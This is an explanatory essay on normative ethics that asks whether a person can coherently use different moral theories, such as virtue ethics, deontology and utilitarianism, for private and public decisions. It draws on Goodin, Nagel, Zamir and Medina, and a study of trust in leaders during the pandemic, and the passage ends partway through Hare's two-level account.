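# Using Different Moral Theories at Different Scales: Is It Coherent?

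## What does it mean to change moral theories with scale?

Switching by scale means applying one moral theory to small or private decisions and another to large or public ones. Plenty of people do this when they stand by their friends without working out whether loyalty will have the best results, yet expect a government to count costs and benefits before it spends a billion pounds. Moral philosophers, however, usually present their theories as rivals, each meant to cover everything a person might do, from returning a borrowed book to declaring war. Whether one person can switch between theories coherently is a question in normative ethics, the part of philosophy that deals with what makes conduct right or wrong.

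One contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as they can with their time and money, uses a different moral theory at each scale. For friends, family and self-care, the contributor uses virtue ethics, which starts from good character. For nations and the relations between them, the contributor puts individual rights first, whatever the expected value in a particular case. For the future of humanity, the contributor uses utilitarianism, which starts from total well-being. The scheme responds to a familiar worry that if we ought to do the most good, it is hard to justify looking after our own children first or stopping work just short of burning out. A utilitarian can reply that people who rest and care for their families do more good in the long run. The contributor finds this reply strained because it seems to require a calculation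 before we may decide to take care of ourselves.

The contributor compares ethics to physics. Physicists use quantum electrodynamics, the theory of electric and magnetic forces between particles, to work out how two electrons move, and general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, to work out how two planets move. They could calculate the gravitational pull between the electrons, but the electric force is so much stronger that the answer would be useless. Most physicists expect to find a single theory behind both, and are happy to use the two in the meantime. The contributor thinks a unified moral theory will probably turn up one day too, and that until then we should use each existing theory over its own range.

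The comparison with physics is appealing but flawed. A physicist may ignore gravity between electrons because it is too weak to make a measurable difference. Moral considerations do not become negligible at small scales in the same way. A reader asked the contributor how to choose between spending $100 on one's family and giving it to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that pays for bed nets. The contributor answered that a single parent who needs the money for the children's medicine should buy the medicine first, even if the illness threatens nobody's life. That may well be right, but the good that $100 could do elsewhere is not negligible just because the decision is a domestic one. The parent needs a reason to set that good aside, and the comparison with physics does not provide one. The contributor did suggest that obligations cancel out as numbers grow, so that a state owes something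 to its children in general but nothing special to any particular child. This would explain why personal ties matter less at larger scales, but not why total well-being should matter less at smaller ones.

Jan Kulveit offers a more careful version in *Deontology and virtue ethics as "effective theories" of consequentialist ethics* (2022). In physics, an effective theory is a simplified model that leaves out whatever does not matter to the problem. Scientists still simulate molecules with what are basically Newton's laws because the full quantum calculation takes too much computation. Someone who has to direct gunfire with a pocket calculator should also use Newton's laws, since working up from the quantum level would fail. Physicists can use the fuller theory to find out where the simpler one becomes unreliable, or to add a small correction to it, as they do when they adjust Newton's law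 of gravity with general relativity. Kulveit treats consequentialism as the fuller theory, which is harder to compute, and rules and virtues as approximations that limited creatures can use.

That solves the problem, but it gives up the equal standing that the two theories have in the forum contributor's picture. In Kulveit's picture, one theory takes priority at every scale and the others are used to carry it out. Anyone who likes the physics comparison has to decide which of these pictures they mean.

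### Three theories and two cases

In a small-scale case, Anna has promised to help her friend Ben move house on Saturday. On Friday, a food bank calls because it is short of volunteers, and she can see that she would do slightly more good there.

The large-scale case is a health budget. Health economists compare treatments by the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY. A year in full health counts as one QALY, and a year in poor health counts as less. Lockwood (1988), in *Quality of Life and Resource Allocation*, discussed the economist Alan Williams's estimates that one QALY cost £11,000 through kidney dialysis at home, £14,000 through dialysis in hospital and £750 through a hip replacement. Williams credited home dialysis with six QALYs per patient, so £1.1 million would treat about seventeen kidney patients and yield 100 QALYs. The same money spent on hip replacements would yield nearly 1,500.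 At the time, hip patients in Britain waited three years on average, and some died waiting. The prices are old, but the method is still in use. NICE, the institute that assesses treatments for the National Health Service, now works with a threshold of £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY.

Consequentialism is the view that the rightness of an act, rule or policy depends only on how good its results are. Utilitarianism is the form of consequentialism that measures results by total well-being, counting everyone equally. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism*, gives the classic version: an act is right if and only if it produces a greater total of good minus bad, for everyone, than any other act open to the agent. On this view Anna's promise matters only through its effects, such as Ben's sore back, his disappointment and the trust she will lose. If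 going to the food bank would still do slightly more good once these are counted, she ought to go. W. D. Ross, writing in 1930, thought this result counted heavily against the theory. The same reasoning supports moving money from kidney treatment to hip treatment. Lockwood points out that someone who cared only about QALYs might keep moving it until the hip queue had gone, even if no long-term dialysis remained. Because QALYs measure health rather than happiness, Lockwood calls the approach welfarist instead of utilitarian, but the two are very similar.

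Deontology is the view that some acts are wrong, or required, even when breaking the rule would bring better results. A constraint is a moral bar on treating someone in a certain way, even to bring about more good. Larry Alexander and Michael Moore, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007), stress that on the familiar forms of the view each agent has to obey the norms, and nobody has the job of maximising obedience to them. Anna may not break her promise even if that would get two other people to keep theirs. She owes Ben her Saturday because the promise is hers. On the budget, a deontologist can borrow Lockwood's argument from need. A person who will die without treatment has a much stronger claim than a person in discomfort, and that claim may hold even if neglecting it would produce more total benefit. Lockwood asks us to imagine that facelifts yielded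 more QALYs per pound than hip replacements, and doubts that anyone would move the money. A deontologist can still consider cost. When two patients need help equally and one is cheaper to treat, Lockwood thinks it fair to treat the cheaper one.

Virtue ethics is the view that right conduct is explained by good character, such as honesty, loyalty and courage. *Virtue Ethics* (2003), by Rosalind Hursthouse and Glen Pettigrove in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a virtue as a disposition that "goes all the way down", unlike the habit of drinking tea, and that includes the reasons a person acts on. Someone who deals honestly because honesty is the best policy does not yet have the virtue. On this view, Anna goes to Ben's because he is her friend and she said she would come. If her father fell ill on Friday night, a loyal friend would ring Ben and stay with her father, and no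 rule about promises has to list that exception in advance. The budget is harder, although virtue ethicists do offer guidance in rules such as "do what is just" and "do not do what is callous". A just official will be moved by the kidney patients' claim, and a compassionate one will also think about the people in pain in the hip queue. The official has to decide using practical wisdom, the ability to see what matters most in a situation, which does not produce a figure in pounds. Someone who is content with virtue ethics in private life might therefore want a different theory for the budget.

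Hursthouse and Pettigrove note that every plausible moral theory has room for virtues, rules and consequences, and that the theories differ over which of these is basic. An official who mentions costs at work and loyalty at home therefore does not change theories just by doing so. Changing theories in the full sense means changing which consideration one treats as basic.

Such a person sends Anna to Ben's house and spends the money on the hip queue. This is awkward because the objection on behalf of the kidney patients looks a lot like the reason for helping Ben. In both cases, somebody has a claim that a better total isn't enough to override. The switcher honours Ben's claim but overrides the patients', and owes them an explanation for treating the two claims differently.

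### What counts as scale

Writers on the subject mean at least three things by scale, often without saying so. The forum contributor mostly means the number of people affected, whether a family, a nation or humanity. Richard Ngo, in *Utilitarianism and its discontents* (2017), pays more attention to the stakes and the kind of relationship. In his account, virtues govern low-stakes dealings between individuals, clear rules govern dealings with the rest of society, and consequences govern high-stakes questions that the rules don't settle, including which rules to have. Amanda Askell's list of large-scale decisions, in *Act utilitarianism* (2017), includes government funding, company policy and the choice of a career, which is a private decision but may matter to a great many people.

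Scale can also mean the difference between public and private roles. Hayward (2023), in *Doing Our “Best”?*, notes that the early utilitarians cared more about social and political reform than about personal decisions. The later tradition, from the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick through Derek Parfit and Peter Singer to effective altruism, treats utilitarianism primarily as a theory of how individuals ought to behave. A utilitarian who applied the theory only to public matters would therefore be closer to the early utilitarians than to their recent successors.

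The scale of a decision can mean how many people it affects, how much each of them stands to lose, or the role of whoever makes it, and these measures can classify the same decision differently. Suppose a hospital doctor has one free dialysis machine and two patients who will die without it, a town council moves bin collection from Tuesday to Wednesday for 50,000 residents, and a rich woman decides to leave her fortune to malaria research. The doctor's decision affects very few people, but each could lose their life, while the council's affects many people and matters little to any of them. By role, the doctor and the council fall into the same group because both act in an official capacity. The woman acts as a private individual, although her decision may save more lives than the doctor will in a whole career.

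Judging a decision's stakes involves a further choice about aggregation, which means adding up the benefits and harms to different people into one total. If the new bin day takes ten minutes from each resident, nobody loses much, but the town loses more than 8,000 hours. Whether that makes the decision a weighty one depends on whether we aggregate, and even some consequentialists refuse to do so in this way.

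Lockwood's subject, the allocation of health care, shows that the ambiguity has practical consequences. He separates macroallocation, which divides money between kinds of treatment, from microallocation, which decides who gets a scarce treatment. He observes that people object less to QALYs in macroallocation, although the same reasoning applies equally to microallocation. At a British Medical Association meeting in 1986, the economist Alan Maynard defended always giving a life-saving treatment to a young, fit patient ahead of an older patient with arthritis. The philosopher John Harris called this indefensible discrimination and proposed a lottery. Both kinds of decision take place inside a public service and both can lead to deaths, so anyone who accepts QALYs for macroallocation but rejects them for microallocation cannot be basing the distinction on public role or on whether lives are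 at stake. They must be basing it on the numbers involved, or perhaps on the fact that the budget-holder never meets the patients.

### Changing the standard or changing the method

A person who reasons one way at home and another at work may be changing either their criterion of rightness or their decision procedure. A criterion of rightness is what makes an act right, whether or not anyone thinks about it when acting. A decision procedure is the method a person uses to decide. Askell illustrates the difference with a gun whose sight is out of line. The goal is to hit the target, but the shooter does better by aiming two feet to the right of it. Sinnott-Armstrong's examples are golf and the stock market. The laws of physics determine where a golf ball goes, but golfers don't have to calculate with them. A good investment is one with a high total return, but the best way to get one may be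 to buy a fund that tracks the whole market instead of picking shares.

Utilitarians have relied on this distinction from the beginning. Jeremy Bentham did not expect anyone to run his calculus before every moral judgement, and John Stuart Mill denied that utilitarianism requires people to keep their minds fixed on the world at large. This is why the first reply to the forum post was that utilitarianism already accounts for the whole pattern.

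We can use Anna's case to tell whether someone has changed the criterion or only the decision procedure. Suppose she knows that the food bank would do slightly more good, with every effect counted, and she goes to Ben's anyway. Someone who has changed only the decision procedure will conclude that she did the wrong thing, by a small margin, out of a habit well worth having, while someone who has changed the criterion will conclude that she did the right thing.

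Ngo changes only the procedure. He defends virtues and rules because he thinks a society that tried to do without them would be worse, and he lets consequences override them when enough is at stake. He thinks it is reasonable to refuse to kill one person to save many, though he admits that refusing leads to a worse outcome. The forum contributor's position is harder to classify, because calling utilitarianism a great tool for global problems sounds like a remark about method, while denying that it is the best theory for smaller problems sounds like one about what makes acts right.

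Sinnott-Armstrong finds nothing incoherent in a decision procedure that differs from the criterion of rightness. Hooker, in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, agrees that consequentialists should tell people to decide mostly by rules, but thinks it can be a problem if they also deny that rules play any part in what makes an act right.

### What "coherent" could mean

"Coherent" is about as ambiguous as "scale". Someone who calls switching theories incoherent could be making any of four objections, and answering one may not answer the others. To illustrate them, suppose Anna is in charge of the health budget, Ben is on dialysis, and years ago she promised him she would keep his unit open.

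At a minimum, Anna should never reach contradictory verdicts. Closing the unit breaks a promise to a friend, which she judges by loyalty, but it is also a budget decision, which she judges by totals. Unless she has a way to handle acts that fall under both theories, she will conclude that she must close the unit and that she must not. Such conflict is not in itself a flaw. Hursthouse and Pettigrove point out that virtues conflict, and so do deontological rules, and that defenders of both approaches try to show that, on closer inspection, only one course is right. Anna needs to be able to do the same across two theories. A tie-breaker, such as a rule that the duties of her office outrank those of friendship, would remove the contradiction.

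Even with a tie-breaker, Anna might reach different verdicts on the same case depending on how someone describes it. Her colleagues might present the closure as a decision about seventeen people in one town, or as one line of a national programme that affects millions. The patients, the money and the hips are the same in both descriptions. If she opposes the closure under one description and approves it under the other, the wording of the briefing paper affects her verdict more than the facts do. She may still change her mind when a new description reveals a new fact.

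One might also want a single justification that explains why loyalty governs at one scale and the total good at another, without itself switching between theories. Ngo has one, since he thinks this division of labour produces the best results. The forum contributor leaves it to a future theory. Someone who switches without such a justification need not contradict herself, but her view would be arbitrary, and she could not tell a kidney patient why the line was drawn where it left him worse off. Philosophers disagree about how much this matters, because those who believe in several basic moral principles may think that justification has to stop somewhere and can stop in more than one place.

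The last complaint is less about the theory than about whether anyone could live with a character like this. We expect virtues to hold steady from one setting to the next. *Moral character* gives the example of a person who tells friends the truth but consistently lies to parents and teachers, and whom we would hardly call honest. Loyalty that lapsed at work might look just as shallow. Ben might also care about the motive. The philosopher Michael Stocker imagined a man who visits a friend in hospital and explains that he came to maximise the general happiness, which makes the visit less enjoyable for the friend. Ngo makes a similar point about a partner who brings breakfast in bed for the good of society, and concedes that people may find it hard or impossible to act on virtues they do not believe in. But a steady character does not require doing the same thing everywhere. A judge who refuses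 to favour her friend in court is not a bad friend, and most of us would think less of her, even as a friend, if she showed favour.

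## Why might public decisions call for more attention to results than private ones?

A judge can appeal to the purpose of a judge's role, but Anna still owes the kidney patients an explanation of why she honoured Ben's claim on Saturday and overrode theirs on Monday. Several writers think she can give one based on what officials know, the tools they work with and the people they serve.

### Goodin's case for utilitarian officials

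The political philosopher Robert Goodin (1995), in *Utilitarianism as a public philosophy*, thinks that twentieth-century utilitarians defended their theory on its weakest ground, as a code of personal conduct. Nobody wants to live like Gradgrind, the man of facts and figures in Dickens's *Hard Times*, and nobody could, since working out the best thing to do would leave no time to do it. Goodin argues that the features that make utilitarianism unappealing as a personal code are virtues in government.

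A utilitarian gives no extra weight to her own friends, history or loyalties. This impersonality makes her a strange friend, but we want it in a public servant, who serves the public at large and must not play favourites. The same is true of calculation. It spoils a kindness between friends, as in Stocker's example of the hospital visit, but an official who acts on her feelings when other people's lives are at stake is irresponsible. Goodin borrows an example from the philosopher R. M. Hare, who thought the worst thing one could say about the Suez expedition of 1956, when Britain and France attacked Egypt, was that the two governments did it without thinking.

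Critics also dislike the idea that only effects on people's satisfactions matter. Goodin is willing to let private individuals follow sacred commandments, or even a code of pointless self-sacrifice. But rulers impose the sacrifice on others, and he says they have no right to wage holy wars for gods their subjects no longer believe in. Sometimes rulers must even do what would ordinarily be wrong to serve the public good, which philosophers call the problem of dirty hands.

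These contrasts are persuasive, but they show only that Anna may not keep the dialysis unit open just because Ben is her friend, not that she must close it. An official can be fair, careful and attentive to results without being a utilitarian. Suppose Anna's rule is to treat people who will otherwise die before people in pain. That rule is impartial between Ben and a stranger, it benefits real people, and she could adopt it after careful thought about the consequences, yet it is not the rule that produces the most QALYs.

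Goodin's other arguments concern what officials can know and do. Private individuals usually know a good deal about their own circumstances, while officials know what will happen to most people most of the time. In Goodin's example, legislators can be confident that a law requiring drivers and passengers to wear seat belts will prevent more deaths than it causes. They also know that a few people will burn to death because their belts kept them from being thrown clear, but they cannot tell who those people will be. A law can also shift general tendencies but cannot adjust to each driver. Similarly, Anna knows what home dialysis does for the average patient, and she cannot write a national budget around the one patient who would do far better.

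So officials have to govern by general rules, and Goodin thinks they also ought to. People can plan their lives around predictable rules. If the rules are few and simple, people will learn them and apply them to themselves, so less policing is needed. This makes Goodin's officials rule utilitarians, who use total well-being to choose rules, rather than act utilitarians, who use it to judge each act. He admits that officials' limited knowledge does not force them to be utilitarians, and only determines which kind they will be if they are already inclined that way.

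Officials' measure of well-being has to be rough too. Pleasures and preferences vary from person to person, but most people need food, health and security, so Goodin tells officials to look at these basic interests. Quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) fit that advice well. In some cases he thinks listing and weighing effects is plainly the right method. He cites American evidence that income support reduced the supply of labour by 4.8 percent and cut poverty by 75 percent. He says that whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much weight we give each effect, which is a matter for political debate.

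#### Special responsibilities

Utilitarianism is often thought unable to justify putting our own children first. Goodin replies that more good is done when particular people look after particular children, so utilitarians have good reason to assign such duties. A civil servant does wrong if he lets his own children go hungry, but he also does wrong if he feeds them first when running a disaster relief programme. His public duty is to ensure that people eat, which does not require him to give them his own food. Goodin gives the example of the Dutch, who have a responsibility to protect one another from floods. They would fully meet it even if they got the Americans to pay for the dykes as a military expense. A duty to make sure that something happens is a duty to produce a result, which utilitarianism can easily accommodate. *Public Service Utilitarianism as a Role Responsibility* (Goodin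 1998) extends the argument from officials to citizens, who also act in a public capacity when they vote.

This describes many public jobs well, but it doesn't fit all of them, because some duties of office are about what the official herself does. A judge has to see that the defendant gets a fair trial, but she also has to refuse bribes herself, just as Anna has to keep her own promise.

#### Does it demand too much, or allow too much?

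Goodin also uses the difference between public and private life to answer the two best-known objections to utilitarianism. One is that the theory demands too much. The philosopher Peter Singer argued that people in rich countries should give so much to famine relief that, as Goodin reads him, they might come close to starving. Part of the burden falls on conscientious givers because their neighbours do nothing. A private individual cannot make the neighbours pay, but a government can, and once everyone contributes, no single person has to give up so much. Where the suffering is so great that even a fair share is heavy, Goodin accepts the result and asks why the rich should expect to escape a tragedy that the poor cannot.

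The legal philosopher Liam Murphy argues that legislators can judge a possible law by the effects it would have, because enforcement and public acceptance secure a high level of compliance. A person deciding how to live has no reason to assume that others will accept the same principle, and Murphy thinks the good it would do if they did is irrelevant. The economist Scott Sumner wrote for Econlib in 2014 that people find utilitarianism too hard to apply consistently in their own lives, but that governments can do so. He makes one exception for open borders, which he considers a sensible policy that would require an unrealistic sacrifice from the public. This exception matters more than he acknowledges, because a shared burden can still be heavy, and the voters who have to bear it can refuse.

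The opposite objection is that utilitarianism allows too much. The standard example is a sheriff who hangs an innocent man to stop a riot that would kill dozens. Goodin grants that officials will face such temptations, but says they cannot make a policy of giving in to them, because policies become public knowledge. Punishment deters only if the innocent escape it. Suppose, in an invented example, that a theft is worth 2 to the thief, punishment is a loss of 10, and the police catch 30 percent of thieves. Stealing then carries an expected loss of 3, which is more than the theft is worth. Now suppose the state also punishes 15 percent of innocent people when this is convenient. Honest people then face an expected loss of 1.5, so stealing adds only another 1.5. That is less than the theft is worth, so crime rises.

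An official might still break the rules in secret. Goodin answers that a practice of keeping secrets is harder to hide than any single secret, and that its discovery would do enormous damage, so even the first secret exception is a serious risk. He concedes that this is not a guarantee, and thinks the utilitarian answer may be right in a truly exceptional case.

Goodin concludes that utilitarian officials would choose nearly the same rules as deontologists. His argument is strong for punishment, because a policy of punishing innocent people would defeat itself once the public knew about it. It is weaker for budgets. A published policy of funding hip replacements before dialysis would cause some anxiety about kidney failure, but it would still produce far more QALYs than it gave up, so publicity would not protect kidney patients.

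#### Is this really a change of theory?

Goodin says that nothing in utilitarianism gives utilitarians a reason to limit its scope. He therefore applies the same criterion of rightness to private and public decisions, and only the decision procedure differs. In a review for the Independent Institute, the economist Leland Yeager wondered whether even the procedure differs, since any sound moral philosophy recommends rules, principles and traits of character for private life too.

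Yeager has a point, and Goodin's own text strengthens it. In the opening chapter, Goodin writes that the circumstances of private life drive us away from applying utilitarianism directly and that those of public life drive us towards it. Three chapters later, he writes that officials have to use a less direct form of the theory than private individuals do. Both statements can be true because officials attend more to results than private individuals do when they choose rules, and less when they apply them. A minister may think openly about total welfare when she writes a rule, but then she has to stick to it. Anna knows enough about Ben to judge each Saturday on its merits, but she would be a poor friend if she were always thinking about total welfare.

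Yeager also complained that Goodin knows little of public choice theory, the branch of economics that studies politicians and officials as people with interests of their own. Goodin expects elections to keep representatives honest over the long run. Anyone less confident of this has a reason to restrict what officials may do in the name of the general good, since the officials who judge what serves it may have a personal stake in the result.

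### Haidt's half of the view

In *The Righteous Mind*, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt says he doesn't know the best moral theory for individuals in their private lives. For laws and policies in Western democracies with some ethnic and moral diversity, however, he thinks "there is no compelling alternative to utilitarianism" (quoted in Juzaszek 2022, *Haidt's Durkheimian Utilitarianism*). He thinks laws should aim, at least as a first approximation, at the greatest total good. Because he names no theory for private life, he is only a partial example of switching theories by scale, though people sometimes cite him as one.

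As Juzaszek reconstructs it, Haidt's position also differs from textbook utilitarianism. Haidt calls himself a rule utilitarian, but he is also a pluralist about value. He holds that several goods matter for their own sake, that they sometimes conflict, and that there is no simple arithmetic for ranking societies. If care, liberty and loyalty have no common unit, an official cannot add them up and look for the largest total. Health economists avoid this problem by counting only health.

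Haidt's appeal to diversity is also open to question, because a state that aims for the greatest total good takes a side against citizens who think it wrong to let one person die so that a hundred others can walk without pain. When citizens disagree about morality, it is natural to look for a policy that weighs everyone's good without endorsing anyone's creed, but this aim does not meet that standard.

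### Nagel on ruthlessness in public life

Goodin and Haidt start with a theory and find it well suited to public life, while Thomas Nagel's *Ruthlessness in Public Life* (1978) starts with a puzzle about blame. Robert McNamara and McGeorge Bundy, whom Nagel holds partly responsible for the more murderous policies of the Vietnam War, went on to run the World Bank and the Ford Foundation. Nagel suspects that even former anti-war demonstrators would have felt only mildly uncomfortable meeting them. Spiro Agnew, the vice-president who resigned in a corruption scandal, could not expect a similar job. Holding public office seems to protect people from blame for what they do in it, and Nagel asks how much of this protection is legitimate.

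He begins by asking whether we can derive public morality from private morality. If we can, officials follow the same principles as everyone else, and these principles merely have unusual consequences in unusual jobs. This seems partly right. People who take office accept an obligation, much as they do when they make a promise, and that obligation limits what else they may consider. That explains why a judge has to ignore most of what she knows about the defendant, and why a foreign minister may put her own country first.

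It also explains why such obligations have limits. Nobody can acquire a duty to kill indebted gamblers by signing a contract as a Mafia hit man, and nobody can commit themselves to their children's interests while completely disregarding everyone else's. Similarly, a defence secretary has the power to kill thousands only because he serves a particular country, but his duties to that country are not necessarily the only limits on how he may use that power. As long as public obligations work like private ones, Nagel sees no reason to think that the end justifies the means in public life.

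Nagel argues that the theory of obligation cannot explain why the content of public duties differs from that of private ones in such a regular way. Officials have to care more about results and be more strictly impartial. To account for this, he turns to two concerns that he finds at the root of all morality. The first is with what will happen, and it requires us to bring about the best overall results. The second is with what one is doing, and it bars us from treating people in certain ways while leaving each of us room for a life of our own, without a constant duty to contribute to the general good.

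In private life, these two concerns together require us not to harm or interfere with others and to help in cases of serious distress, but otherwise leave us free to pursue our own projects and love some people more than others. Nagel then applies the same concerns directly to institutions. A health service has no private life to protect and no friends to favour. It serves a great many people and divides decisions and their execution among many people. It therefore has no room for personal attachment, at least in dealings with citizens, and must meet a strict requirement of equal treatment. Some of the bars on coercion, manipulation and obstruction grow weaker, though they don't vanish, and results count for more.

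On Nagel's account, public and private morality come from a common source that yields different principles for institutions and for individuals, so neither is derived from the other. Nagel compares this with John Rawls's point that utilitarians can justify a practice whose rules forbid its participants to reason as utilitarians. But Nagel does not take the common source to be utilitarian. The results he wants institutions to pursue can include equality and liberty as well as welfare, and he thinks morality should rest on what is acceptable to each person, rather than on a view that combines everyone's interests and lets the majority's prevail.

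#### Taxation and conscription

Nagel's main example is redistribution. Suppose someone who earns $2,000 a year points a gun at someone who earns $100,000 and takes his wallet. Most of us call that robbery, and Nagel thinks it wrong even if the money goes to a good use. Now suppose the federal government withholds part of the richer person's salary, under threat of prison, and gives some of it to the poorer one as food stamps or health care. This too takes money from the richer person by threat of force, but Nagel thinks the means are legitimate.

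Nagel emphasizes that an institution taxes the rich man impersonally, under general rules. A robbery sets one person's will against another's, and even charity disturbs relations between individuals in a way that an automatic deduction does not. Nagel calls it a desperate measure to say that the rich man agreed to the tax by voting or using public services. He argues that the legislature has its authority because it answers to voters at intervals and because a constitution protects individual rights, and neither fact means that each taxpayer consented. He adds that we cannot break a system of redistributive taxation down into many small acts, each permissible for a private person. If that is right, private principles alone could never have produced it.

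Conscription is a harsher example. When a gang is robbing two people, one victim may not force the other to help him fight if the other would rather hand over his money. But a state may, in some circumstances, force a man to try to kill people who are trying to kill him.

Anyone who believes that no group can have a right its members lack will reject both examples. Libertarians such as Robert Nozick liken income tax to forced labour, and Nagel does not try to refute them here. He says that taxation, within proper limits, is acceptable whatever we call it. But for readers who already accept taxes and not muggings, the tax example is strong evidence that what is permissible can depend on whether an act is private or public, even when the amounts and the two people stay the same.

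#### The limits that remain

Nagel thinks the strongest constraints of private morality still bind governments, even when there are extremely powerful reasons to break them. If results were the only basis of public morality, he writes, a large enough interest could justify torture and massacre. Different institutions are responsible for different parts of public morality. Courts protect individual rights and enforce impartiality, which leaves a ministry free to concentrate on results within the limits the courts set. An official who considers only her own job may conclude that only results matter, but her job is legitimate only because other institutions enforce those limits.

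Nagel gives three reasons why office-holders lose sight of those limits. They don't take bribes or enrich their families, and come to think this personal honesty justifies everything else they do. They have an obligation to a particular group, and come to believe they may not consider anyone outside it. And many public jobs really are about results, so the people who hold them forget the conditions that make such jobs acceptable. Nagel adds that the impersonal manner of high office partly disguises the fact that exercising power is intensely personal and usually enjoyable. An official ordered to take part in a judicial murder or a war of unjust aggression has to refuse and, if possible, resist. Defects in the institution may excuse him a little, but the excuse gets weaker as his power and independence increase.

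On this account, Anna can explain herself without changing theories, because the same two concerns give her reason to honor her commitment to Ben on Saturday and to think about totals on Monday. It is less clear whether she may close the unit. If a policy has to be acceptable to each person, the patient who will die has a better reason to reject it than the patient who will go on limping. Nagel says only that results should count for more in public life, not how much more, and he calls the point at which the end stops justifying the means one of the hardest lines to draw in public policy.

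### Losing options is not losing constraints

Some people accept that a form of deontology may be correct for individuals but hold that legislators, judges and regulators should be consequentialists. In *Private and public morality*, a chapter of their book on law and economics, Eyal Zamir and Barak Medina argue that this view usually rests on confusing constraints with options. A constraint forbids an act, whereas an option permits us not to bring about the best result, as when someone spends a free Saturday at the beach when the food bank is short of volunteers.

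The distinction between options and constraints weakens much of Goodin's list. The objection that utilitarianism demands too much is about options, and so is most of the objection that it is too impersonal. Goodin is right that officials don't have such options. A minister may not neglect the poor to have a quieter year, or send the relief trucks to her cousins. But it does not follow that she is free of constraints, such as the one against killing. In Nagel's account, the options nearly disappear in dealings with citizens, while the constraints survive in a weaker form.

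Zamir and Medina also say that the view confuses the actor's perspective with that of an outside reviewer. Suppose a regulator has to decide whether surgeons may kill one healthy patient to save five others with his organs. Any constraint on the surgeons bears on the regulator's decision, because he is deciding what they may do. But he can easily view the matter from outside, as a comparison of five deaths with one, because he won't do the killing himself.

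In *Law, Economics, and Morality*, Zamir and Medina (2010) propose that public policy use cost-benefit analysis with moral constraints built in. A law that infringes a constraint is permissible only if its net benefits pass a threshold, which they express as a mathematical function and apply to free speech, discrimination, counter-terrorism and other areas of law. A ministry that adopted their method would count results as carefully as Goodin wants, but it would sometimes have to reject a law whose benefits outweighed its costs.

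Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule, two American legal scholars, deny that governments can appeal to constraints in this way. In *Is Capital Punishment Morally Required?* (2005), they considered the possibility that each execution deters several murders. Even then, many people would oppose the death penalty because they think killing is worse than letting others die. Sunstein and Vermeule answer that the distinction between acts and omissions does not work for governments as it may for individuals. A government always has some policy towards murder, and its choice of policy affects how many people die. If abolishing the death penalty leads to more murders, the state cannot claim that it merely failed to act.

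Sunstein and Vermeule are right that a government cannot dismiss a murder as none of its business, as a private citizen in another city usually can. This gives the state a strong duty to prevent murders, but it does not permit every means of preventing them. Their argument seems to treat a constraint as an excuse for doing nothing, when its purpose is to rule out certain ways of treating people. Hanging a man and failing to catch a killer can both result from a state's choices, but they are different things done to different people. Nagel's remark about torture and massacre applies here too. If the distinction between doing harm and failing to prevent it had no force for governments, a ministry that framed an innocent man to calm a mob would be morally no different from one that refused and failed to hold the mob back. There is also a separate argument about whether convicted murderers have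 forfeited their claim not to be killed, so one could support the death penalty without accepting any general claim about governments.

### What people expect of their leaders

Goodin's argument depends on the idea that we want public figures to show the traits we dislike in friends. Jim Everett, Clara Colombatto and colleagues (2021) tested a similar idea during the COVID-19 pandemic in *Moral dilemmas and trust in leaders during a global health crisis*. Between 26 November and 22 December 2020, they recruited participants in 22 countries on six continents, with 23,929 remaining after the main exclusions. Participants read about leaders who took either a utilitarian or a non-utilitarian side in a current debate.

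The researchers split utilitarianism into two parts. The first, instrumental harm, means sacrificing some people for the greater good. Three debates were about this: whether to give young and healthy patients priority for ventilators, relax lockdown for the sake of overall well-being, and make people carry devices that traced their movements. The second part, impartial beneficence, means counting everyone's welfare equally. Two debates were about whether a country should keep its medicines and protective equipment for its citizens or send them wherever they would do the most good.

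Participants then rated their trust in the leader from 1 to 7. In the debates over instrumental harm, utilitarian leaders averaged 3.35 and their opponents 4.95. In the debates over impartial beneficence, participants trusted utilitarians more, giving them an average of 4.51 against 3.98 for leaders who put their own citizens first. Participants also voted for a leader to control $87.89 that a separate group of 100 Americans had given to UNICEF, and the leader could keep some of the money. When the issue was instrumental harm, 28 percent chose the utilitarian over the non-utilitarian, compared with 60 percent when it was impartial beneficence. The pattern appeared in all 22 countries. It was weakest in places such as Israel and China and strongest in places such as Norway and the United Arab Emirates.

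The finding about sacrifice is better supported than the other. After the researchers adjusted the votes for participants' backgrounds and their own opinions on each policy, the estimated share for the impartial utilitarian fell to 50 percent, which is no advantage, and the share for the one willing to sacrifice people fell to 21 percent. The result from one of their preregistered statistical models did not reach their threshold for significance, although the other models they tried gave results in the same direction. Nearly half of the participants failed a comprehension check on the voting task, but including them in the analysis changed the results little. The leaders were anonymous and hypothetical, and people may judge a president they have known for years differently. The team did not ask about friends or neighbours, so the results don't show that people hold leaders to a different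 standard from anyone else.

They do show that people judge the utilitarian virtues separately. Participants gave impartial leaders higher ratings, even those who would send medicine abroad, which is more than Nagel thinks a state has to do. But they disliked leaders who were ready to sacrifice some people for others. Zamir and Medina make roughly the same distinction between impartiality and infringing constraints.

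A utilitarian could say that the participants were mistaken, since public opinion cannot settle what officials ought to do. But she cannot ignore their views, because distrust has consequences. Everett and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who trusted their leaders and health authorities were more likely to follow public health advice. A health minister who announces that she will let some patients die for the greater good may find that fewer people listen when she asks them to get vaccinated, and she has to count that loss if she wants the best results.

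## Can one theory recommend different ways of thinking at different scales?

The usual defence of people who seem to switch theories by scale is two-level utilitarianism, which keeps total well-being as the criterion of rightness for every decision but lets the decision procedure vary. A minister who considers the damage that distrust would do may conclude, for purely utilitarian reasons, that she should think less like a utilitarian. On this view, Anna can think about loyalty on Saturday and QALYs on Monday without changing theories, as long as each habit does the most good where she uses it.

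### From Sidgwick to Hare

In *The Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick says the most obvious way to apply utilitarianism is to compare all the pleasures and pains we can foresee from each option and choose the option with the best balance. But he denies that people must consciously aim at the end that makes acts right. If experience shows that people produce more happiness when they often act from motives other than a general love of humanity, he says, utilitarians should prefer those motives.

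About a century later, R. M. Hare turned this remark into an account of how moral thinking works. In *Moral Conflicts* (1978), he imagines having promised his children a picnic on the river at Oxford when a lifelong friend arrives from Australia for one afternoon and wants to see the colleges. He thinks he ought to keep his promise and ought to show his friend round, but he can't do both.

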